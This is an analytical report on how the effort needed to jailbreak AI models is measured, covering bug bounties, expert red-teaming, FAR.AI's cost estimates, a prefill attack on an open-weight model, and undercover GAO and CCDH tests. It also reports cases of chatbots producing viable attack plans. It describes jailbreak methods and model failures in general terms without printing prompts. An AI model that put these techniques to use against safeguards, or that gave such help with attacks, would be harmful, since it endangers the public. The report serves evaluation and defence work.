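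The pay is also modest, at about $20 per hour of estimated effort for the private bounty and about $15 for the public demonstration. A skilled professional could probably earn more elsewhere, unless they were fairly confident of winning the top prize. Anthropic has since raised that prize, first to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and then to $35,000. It chose participants for the first bounty partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible when handing out questions about weapons, but it means the testers differ from the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

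Confidentiality rules put off some testers. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which now focuses on biological threats, sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's permission to describe any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic alone decides what a report is worth. OpenAI's programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

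Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that developers grade their own safeguards against criteria that outsiders can't see, and have an incentive to play down what testers find. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or had a reasonable time to do so, and they want an independent body to grade reports and pass them to every affected company. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both could benefit from better terms. But the Gray Swan results support their case for sharing reports between companies, because they show that attacks often work on several companies' models. A researcher bound by one company's agreement may not be free to warn the others.

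Ordinary computer security has looser rules. Anthropic's public bounty for flaws in its software asks researchers to agree the timing of publication with the company, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. It does not pay for jailbreaks, but gives an email address for reporting them. One argument for treating jailbreaks differently is that a published one could give anyone dangerous information until the developer blocks it, though this argument is much weaker afterwards. Anthropic has also opened an unpaid channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement.

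Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google instead relies on the feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and that the forms have no place to describe a method.

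Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute broadly welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* says they also warned that a company without mature procedures for handling reports may mishandle the ones it gets. Barton-Cooper had such an experience in October 2025. He emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

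## Expert tests: the time and money needed to break a model

Some testers try to measure attackers' effort directly, whereas bug bounty organisers can only estimate it. These testers expect a determined attacker to succeed eventually, so they record how much skilled time or money the attack takes.

### Hours of expert work

By December 2025, red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems reliably gave forbidden information, and their answers were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

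But some systems took far more work to break than others. In May 2024, the institute had reported that basic jailbreaks worked on every model it tested, and that some models gave harmful answers even without a jailbreak. Its later report compares two systems, released six months apart, that were both tested on biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

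This 40-fold difference, mentioned earlier, comes from one search per system, and luck affects how long a search takes. If the two systems were equally hard to break and testers found successful attacks at random times, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in about 2.4% of such comparisons. So the later system was probably harder to break, but "40 times" is a very imprecise estimate of how much harder. The experts also had to invent something new, which is at least as informative as the ratio.

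In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" but reports that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. One model took about five hours on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Companies have put most of their effort into a few subjects, and some classifiers cover only one. The institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard strictly. It also found that a model answered some harmful requests within a guarded subject without a jailbreak.

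Davies thinks this is why outsiders find the evidence so confusing. A system card can correctly report that a model strongly resists biological misuse even when people on social media get it to write something toxic soon after its release.

The institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to break. It compared models' resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent contest with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. These scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with about 20 models, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.66. Davies argues more convincingly that the improvement with ability is modest, while the 40-fold increase in effort came after companies invested specifically in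 safeguards.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, measures effort in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026 with 360 harmful requests, split evenly between five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half of them. It then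 tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests under the same rule, and used the full set only for those that passed.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Headline cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
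| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. This is compatible with the Italian study in which adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded up to 8.5% of the time, since that rate is far below 75%.

Experience made a large difference on the two weak models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so Timm and colleagues think the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

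The headline costs for Grok and Gemini are simple averages: the money spent on testing a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also make a more careful estimate, which is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

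Their imaginary attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise tests it on 95 more to make sure it is reliable. To use made-up numbers, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 20% of combinations survive the first check, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per combination on average and tries about 50 combinations, which takes 1,350 attempts and costs $67.50. Testing every combination on all 103 requests would take 5,150 attempts and cost $257.50.

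The correction raises the cost when the successful combinations resemble each other, treating ten versions of one trick as one weakness. This is questionable, because an attacker who picks combinations at random from the same pool will reach the first success just as soon whether or not the successes are alike. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten at once.

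By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. Both ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The dollar amounts change a lot with the team's assumptions, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

### What "over $14,000" means

The team found no universal jailbreak, so it couldn't measure the cost of finding one. The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning as the upper limits for bug bounties in the previous section. If 1,000 random combinations include no universal jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 are universal. An attacker would then have to try more than 333 combinations on average to find one, and Timm and colleagues estimate that 333 attempts would cost $14,200.

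This is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a combination that works, although they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker who tried them at random would have a 39% chance of finding one for less than half the average cost. At that rate, 300,000 of the 100 million combinations would work.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 figure for biology. The four companies' models are unlikely to be equally hard to break in biology, so the figure mostly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random combinations on Fable 5 and again found nothing, the price would have gone up about tenfold with no change in the model.

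The headline comparison also mixes the two methods, since $58 is a simple average and $14,200 comes from the more careful estimate. The careful estimate puts the typical cost for Grok 4.5 at $164, which reduces the gap between the strongest and weakest models from about 240-fold to about 87-fold. The gap is still very large, and both cost estimates are minimums.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates its results when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. The previous model, Grok 4.3, had ten in that domain, all among the expert's combinations, so xAI may have fixed something. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

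The judge may also have contributed to the zeros in biology. FAR.AI staff checked 600 of its verdicts by hand. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks, but it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and a third of successful ones in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every biology jailbreak, one that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The real effect is probably smaller, because the strongest attacks tend to produce fuller answers, which should be easier to recognise, and ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is rather weak evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are well defended there.

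This problem is less worrying for the Claude and GPT models. The staff read 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after rechecking the disputed cases, found no successful jailbreak that the judge had missed.

FAR.AI's estimate includes what the model's developer charges for each attempt, but an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would also have to build one. The estimate also leaves out the work of sending hundreds or thousands of requests about weapons without getting banned, which could be the hardest part. These two omissions make the weak models look cheaper to misuse than they are. The judge, like StrongREJECT, doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so $58 might buy a jailbreak that yields wrong instructions. Timm and colleagues accept that their figures are better for comparing models than as absolute prices.

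### Why an expert and a toolkit get different results

The UK institute broke every system it tested, while FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of two leading models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without breaking either. The results differ partly because the institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and the two FAR.AI tested came out in 2026.

The attackers were also very different. FAR.AI's toolkit sends a fixed attack, records the result and moves on to the next, without analysing why an attack failed. The team left out methods that revise an attack based on the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The team acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about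 the leaderboard, Gleave says explicitly that it isn't the hardest possible test.

The institute's experts do work out why an attack failed. When the known techniques stop working, they invent another, as they did during those seven hours. If a developer has learned to block all 67 building blocks, an attacker who spends another $14,000 recombining them may get nothing, while an expert with a new idea may succeed in a day. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,050, less than a tenth of $14,000.

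The $1,050 figure can't be taken as the true price, because very few people could do what the institute's experts did. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. Its experts have practised on dozens of systems, and companies have sometimes given them inside information. FAR.AI's result is therefore more relevant to an unskilled attacker who relies on published tricks, and the institute's is more relevant to a government or a well-funded group that can hire specialists.

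Unskilled attackers can still benefit from skilled ones' work, however, because a universal jailbreak is reusable. Only the first person has to spend time and money finding it. If that person publishes it, everyone else can use it for free until the developer blocks it. A high cost-to-break therefore protects against unskilled attackers only as long as skilled ones keep their jailbreaks private or the developer responds quickly.

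### Models that anyone can run

Finding a jailbreak costs almost nothing for some open-weight models. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around three trillion parameters, in October 2026. FAR.AI tested the model the following month.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of direct requests, but to as many as 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time. This looks like the shallow refusal that Qi and colleagues found in small models. The attack worked in every domain the researchers tested. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did just as badly in FAR.AI's earlier *Security Stress Test*.

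Tested only with direct requests, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have ranked among the safest models in the world. The attack needs no search and no adjustment for each request, so the attacker's main expense is the hardware to run such a large model. Anyone who runs the model controls the whole conversation, including the opening of the answer, and Moonshot can't ban them or update their copy.

Moonshot did curb the model's hacking ability, one precaution that a jailbreak can't easily undo. This should limit what an attacker gets after the refusals fail.

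The previous version, Kimi K3, was much easier to misuse than a well-guarded American model, but also considerably less useful to a hacker. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. In an attack on a simulated company network, however, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

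### Success rates on current models

Most public comparisons still report how often attacks succeed, and their results give only a rough idea of effort. Gray Swan tests models with jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical and biological weapons, both in single prompts and in conversations. It reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. Its figures for three models from November 2026 are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
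|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 34 attempts on average to get one harmful biological answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 16 attempts for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are only rough guides because requests vary in difficulty. One harmful answer is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so a model could produce one in 34 attempts and still pass FAR.AI's test perfectly.

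All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, although biology is supposed to be among the best-defended subjects. The biological requests may be milder, or the attacks may be better. Outsiders can't tell which, because Gray Swan keeps its requests private to stop developers from training on them.

Persistence takes little time or money, and Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, has measured how much it helps attackers. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the models. Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time.

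| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 failed at almost the same rate on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations.

Longer conversations don't always make a model more likely to fail. Amazon's three Nova models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, and for Nova Lite the difference was about 35 percentage points. The single prompts used fixed templates, while the conversations used other strategies, such as role-play and reframing a refusal, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of persistence from the effect of different attacks. Many of the failures on single prompts also involved fairly mild subjects, such as profanity, so the rates don't measure how hard it would be to get help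 with a weapon.

Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's optional reasoning step, which runs before it answers, cut the success rate of attacks in conversations by almost 45 percentage points. Timm and colleagues expected reasoning to make models harder to jailbreak, so they ran the two weakest models on their leaderboard at the highest reasoning setting available. A business that turns reasoning off to save money may unknowingly make its product much easier to attack. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would have, so the effect on a particular product could be smaller.

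None of these figures accounts for over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index meant to correct for this. The company, which compares AI models, combines four public tests with its own test, which uses common jailbreak techniques. A model's score is an average of how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, with refusals weighted more heavily.

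The weight given to refusals in a combined score can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and answers 98%. Y scores higher, by 92.7 to 89.3, if refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, but X scores higher, by 96.1 to 90.8, if it counts nine times as much. A hospital laboratory and the maker of a homework app could reasonably prefer different weights, so the two separate rates are more useful to them than the combined score.

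The index sensibly tests each model roughly as an attacker would encounter it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters those include, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters.

### The cheapest model that is good enough

An attacker refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI therefore argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security depends on the weakest leading models. If an attacker can use any of the four models on the leaderboard for a chemical weapon, getting past safeguards costs only as much as breaking Grok 4.5, the cheapest of the four to break, and Anthropic could double its spending on Fable 5's defences without changing that cost.

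The argument holds only if the weaker model can do the job. Many models can handle simple tasks, but perhaps only the best-defended ones can help with the hardest tasks, and then their safeguards matter a great deal. Kimi K3's 17 steps out of 32 would not have got an attacker all the way through the simulated network.

This advantage doesn't last, because cheaper models keep improving. The UK AI Security Institute says strong safeguards on the leading systems give others time to prepare for a dangerous ability before it becomes widely available. In December 2025, it cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that is still about right, even an unbreakable safeguard on the best model delays misuse of a new ability by less than a year, unless open-model developers leave that ability out.

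## Undercover tests by people posing as ordinary users

Most of the testers described so far had the developer's cooperation or sent their attacks through the interfaces that programmers use. Someone planning a crime is more likely to open an account on a consumer chatbot. Undercover testers also open consumer accounts, without telling the company, so they face the same safeguards as ordinary customers, including monitoring and account bans.

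GAO used this method on government agencies long before trying it on AI companies. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes a team, set up in 2005, that tested agencies' defences without warning them. GAO then briefed each agency's officials on any weaknesses it found. Secrecy matters because an organisation that expects a test can prepare for it. For example, an AI company that knew which account belonged to a tester could watch that account unusually closely.

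### GAO's four tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security or cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, reports tests from that spring. GAO tested the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled them A to D, but did not publish which letter belonged to which company.

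According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on GAO's work, the investigators opened individual accounts under false identities and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. Each test would end when the chatbot produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any.

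The investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. Stopping there would have produced a success rate of zero and repeated the mistake that Nasr and colleagues found in static tests of published defences. The investigators then improvised follow-up questions based on each chatbot's answers, using what GAO calls common techniques for bypassing safeguards. All four chatbots produced a plan, each in less than 12 hours. Every plan included a method and a location, and three also included a suggested time for the attack. GAO withheld the prompts and the dangerous details.

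GAO's 12 hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to break a model's biological safeguards. Those experts were looking for a universal jailbreak in one of the best-guarded subjects, while GAO's investigators needed only one plan, on subjects that companies may guard less strictly. This difference also helps explain why GAO succeeded on every chatbot, while FAR.AI, using fixed attacks a few months later, found no universal jailbreak for the newest Claude and GPT models, even on explosives.

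The personas' ignorance of AI is weak evidence about what a real novice could do, because the people behind them knew enough to get past the refusals. As professional investigators, they were probably also better than most people at recognising a workable plan and spotting what it lacked.

### Checking the plans

GAO put more work into checking the answers than most laboratory testers, who usually rely on automated judges. According to Brinsa, GAO's investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They visited suggested locations, photographed suggested materials for sale and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities.

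Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the checks found roads in the wrong place in one plan and high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets in another. GAO still judged all four plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out, whether or not the attack succeeded. This seems reasonable because an attacker who visited the site would notice the same errors, though the attacker would still have to do part of the work.

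According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh told an interviewer that experts had confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate. The investigators never built a device, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step, but expert opinion is still much better evidence than an AI judge's score.

The tests also covered monitoring, which most laboratory tests leave out. One company suspended the covert account, but only after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A suspension can stop someone from asking more questions, but not from using the answers they already have. Monitoring therefore helps much less against a plan that takes under 12 hours than against a biological weapons project that takes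 months.

### The companies' replies

All four companies sent GAO comments for publication. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify it, according to Mascaro. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so it isn't clear what information Anthropic lacked. Anthropic also said it uses several safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. That is sensible, but GAO was testing all of Claude's safeguards together.

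FedScoop reports that all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release.

The products had indeed changed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before GAO's findings came out. But newer models are not always safer, as the Italian study of three Claude models showed, and GAO has not published a repeat of its tests. The best evidence on the companies' claims comes from FAR.AI, which in July 2026 could still cheaply jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about explosives. FAR.AI failed to jailbreak the Claude and GPT models, which makes Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims more plausible, but it did not try the kind of improvised conversation that had worked for GAO.

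### Three answers in 325

GAO counted the ChatGPT test as a success for the attacker. But Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and told GAO that only three of them, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy expectations.

Both can be right, because OpenAI graded single answers, whereas GAO judged what the investigators had at the end. As discussed earlier, these two methods can give the same conversation very different scores. The investigators might have needed only three detailed answers, but OpenAI's percentage also depends on how many harmless or refused questions they happened to ask. If they had asked another 325 questions and got acceptable answers to all of them, the failure rate would have fallen to 0.46%, but the plan would have been just as dangerous.

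The danger may also have come from combining individually harmless answers. A plan for an attack can include the date of a public event or the layout of a neighbourhood, facts that a chatbot should normally give anyone who asks. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that filters can miss such combinations, and so can someone who reviews one answer at a time.

Finally, OpenAI checked whether each answer met its policy, while GAO judged whether a person could probably carry out the resulting plan. If the policy permits answers that are useful to an attacker, a model can follow it almost perfectly and still help with an attack. The fault would then lie in the policy rather than in the training or the filters. Readers can't tell which of these explanations matters most, because GAO withheld the conversations.

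Walsh described a similar disagreement with one of the companies, which he did not name. It said that of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. In a GAO video interview reported by FedScoop, Walsh said the investigators had got the information they were after, so the safeguards hadn't worked. The company's three categories cover nearly all the answers, so if its count was roughly right, much of what GAO considered dangerous must have been in answers that the company considered benign or safely redirected.

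A system that tracked refusals across a whole account might have stopped the test before the plan was complete. About a third of the 300 prompts were refused, so one account collected about 100 refusals in a short time. Many of them presumably concerned bombs or the electrical grid, and an ordinary customer would hardly ever collect so many. An attacker could spread the questions over several accounts, but that would at least take more work.

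### How much four tests can establish

GAO's one success with each of the four chatbots proves that someone using an ordinary customer's account could get past their safeguards in spring 2026, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen. If investigators as skilled as GAO's succeed in a share p of such tests, the chance of four successes in four tests is p^4, which is below 5% only if p is less than about 47%. The results are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from 47% to 100%. For a single chatbot, the lower limit is 5%, because GAO tested each one only once.

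The tests can't be used to rank the chatbots either. Anthropic rightly objected to the comparison between models, since each chatbot was tested only once and the tests used two different scenarios. If chatbot A had taken longer than chatbot C, the reason could have been the safeguards, the scenario or luck. GAO avoided most of this problem by keeping the names secret, but that also means customers can't use the results to choose a safer product, and outsiders can't check whether a particular company has fixed what GAO found.

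A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the chatbots assembled existing information into viable plans within hours, a task that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO measured the time with the chatbots but did not have anyone attempt the same task without AI, so "weeks or months" is an estimate.

The comparison matters because safeguards are only useful against misuse to the extent that the model gives uplift, meaning that a person can do more with it than with other available tools. To measure uplift, GAO could have randomly assigned more people to use either chatbots or only a search engine, and had experts grade the plans without knowing which group had produced them. If the search-engine group took 15 hours on average and the chatbot group took 10, the chatbots would have saved five hours, which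 is much less alarming than saving weeks. GAO's tests are compatible with either result.

Hassan's public statement left out these qualifications. She said a terrorist could log on and, in less than 12 hours, "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. GAO warned that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, and Mascaro reports that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks. People have already used chatbots to plan real attacks, which a later section covers, so the case for acting doesn't depend entirely on GAO.

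### Ten chatbots and openly violent users

An earlier undercover investigation found that many chatbots would help without the workarounds GAO's investigators needed to get past refusals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Their testers posed as teenagers who were fairly obviously planning violence.

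Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. The scenarios were set in the US and the EU. The testers posed as users planning an attack before asking about locations and weapons, according to CCDH's description, quoted in the blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of incels (an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a sex life).

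Across all ten products, about 75% of responses gave what CCDH called "actionable assistance", and only 12% discouraged violence. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. The differences between products were large:

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| DeepSeek | Helped in 96% |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
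| Claude | Refused in 68%, discouraged violence in 76% |

SOFX, a news site, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Replika each helped in most tests. Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, was the only one that explicitly encouraged violence. In one exchange it suggested that the user beat up a politician.

Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, more often than it refused, so in at least 8% of responses it discouraged violence without refusing. Claude also accounted for most of the discouragement in the study. The average across all ten products was 12%, which leaves an average of about 5% for the other nine if every product gave the same number of responses.

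Gizmodo called the findings striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are enough to distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but too few to distinguish it from DeepSeek, whose rate differs from Perplexity's by four percentage points. Counting each scenario only once, to be cautious, we get 18 out of 18 in which Perplexity helped and about six in which Claude did. If the two products were equally likely to help, a gap that large in Perplexity's favour would arise by chance less than once in 50,000 comparisons. The result is specific to these scenarios, however, and GAO's investigators still got a plan out of Claude a few months later.

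The two investigations tested different abilities. GAO's investigators bypassed safeguards, and Anthropic's reply suggests that they lied about why they wanted the information. CCDH's testers put warning signs in their conversations and checked whether the chatbot took them into account. ChatGPT, for instance, offered campus maps to a user asking about school violence. A new student could have asked for the same map, so the request alone gave a filter no reason to block it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information needed to recognise harm, but here the conversation contained that information.

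This makes the failures less excusable than those in GAO's tests, and probably easier to fix, since Claude and My AI refused most of the time. But "actionable assistance" is a much lower standard than a viable plan. A map is easy to find elsewhere, so including one in an answer may be a serious failure of judgement but help the attacker very little. The 75% figure is best read as a measure of how often chatbots ignored warning signs. It doesn't measure how often their answers would have enabled a teenager to do something new.

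CCDH campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, so it had an interest in alarming results. However, bias against the industry as a whole would not easily explain the gap between products. Several of the companies replied that they had improved safety since the tests. As with GAO, the delay before publication gave them time to do so, but it made the results harder to apply to the products people were using by then.

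### Realism and repeatability

The main advantage of undercover tests is that they cover the whole product: the model, its system prompt, any classifiers, monitoring and account rules. The Cisco and Italian researchers left out most of these layers and expected that real products might do better. In GAO's tests, however, the added layers did not protect any of the four products.

Undercover testers see only the finished product, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. GAO could see that a chatbot refused one request and answered the next, but not whether a classifier had missed the second request or had never checked it. SecureBio could trace the failure in GPT-6.2 Astra to the model's own training because OpenAI supplied versions with and without classifiers. An undercover tester can't ask for those versions without revealing that they are a tester.

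Repeating an undercover test is also difficult. Companies update their chatbots without much notice, and testers can't control which version they get. CCDH could at least put the same questions to a later version and compare the rates. GAO's investigators improvised most of their prompts in response to particular answers, so a second team would have a different conversation. GAO could still rerun the exercise with the same scenarios, time limit and kinds of tester, and record how long it takes to break each chatbot. If testers took 11 hours to break a company's product in 2026 and failed to break it in the full 24 hours in 2027, that would be some evidence of improvement, though GAO would need several runs on each product to rule out luck.

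## Case report: the bypass that suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, because researchers at Amazon had got past some of the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. Security experts disagree about whether those safeguards failed, partly because Anthropic's claims about them were easy to misread.

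### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking, to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It put Fable 5 on general sale with new classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

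Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test of an ability that the classifiers restricted: writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for part of the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 is mainly dangerous if it gives attackers abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

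According to the launch post, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But according to the system card, the hours are a rough estimate based on about 100,000 attempts, and the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. As calculated earlier, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak can't rule out a rate of three per 1,000 hours.

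A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. At the public bounty's rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts, we would expect 0.04 successes in 2,000, so this result adds very little evidence. The participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a paying customer might. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* later mistakenly described the 1,000 hours as testing of Fable 5. The launch post, read alone, could easily give that impression.

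Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Anthropic gave them the final version of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a long one. In the launch post, Anthropic mentioned this only as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time they took did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

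Another outside tester, which Anthropic didn't name, reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests about hacking, even when the tester used 30 public jailbreaks. The institute had needed only hours to get answers to similar requests, so this result mostly shows that the public jailbreaks were out of date.

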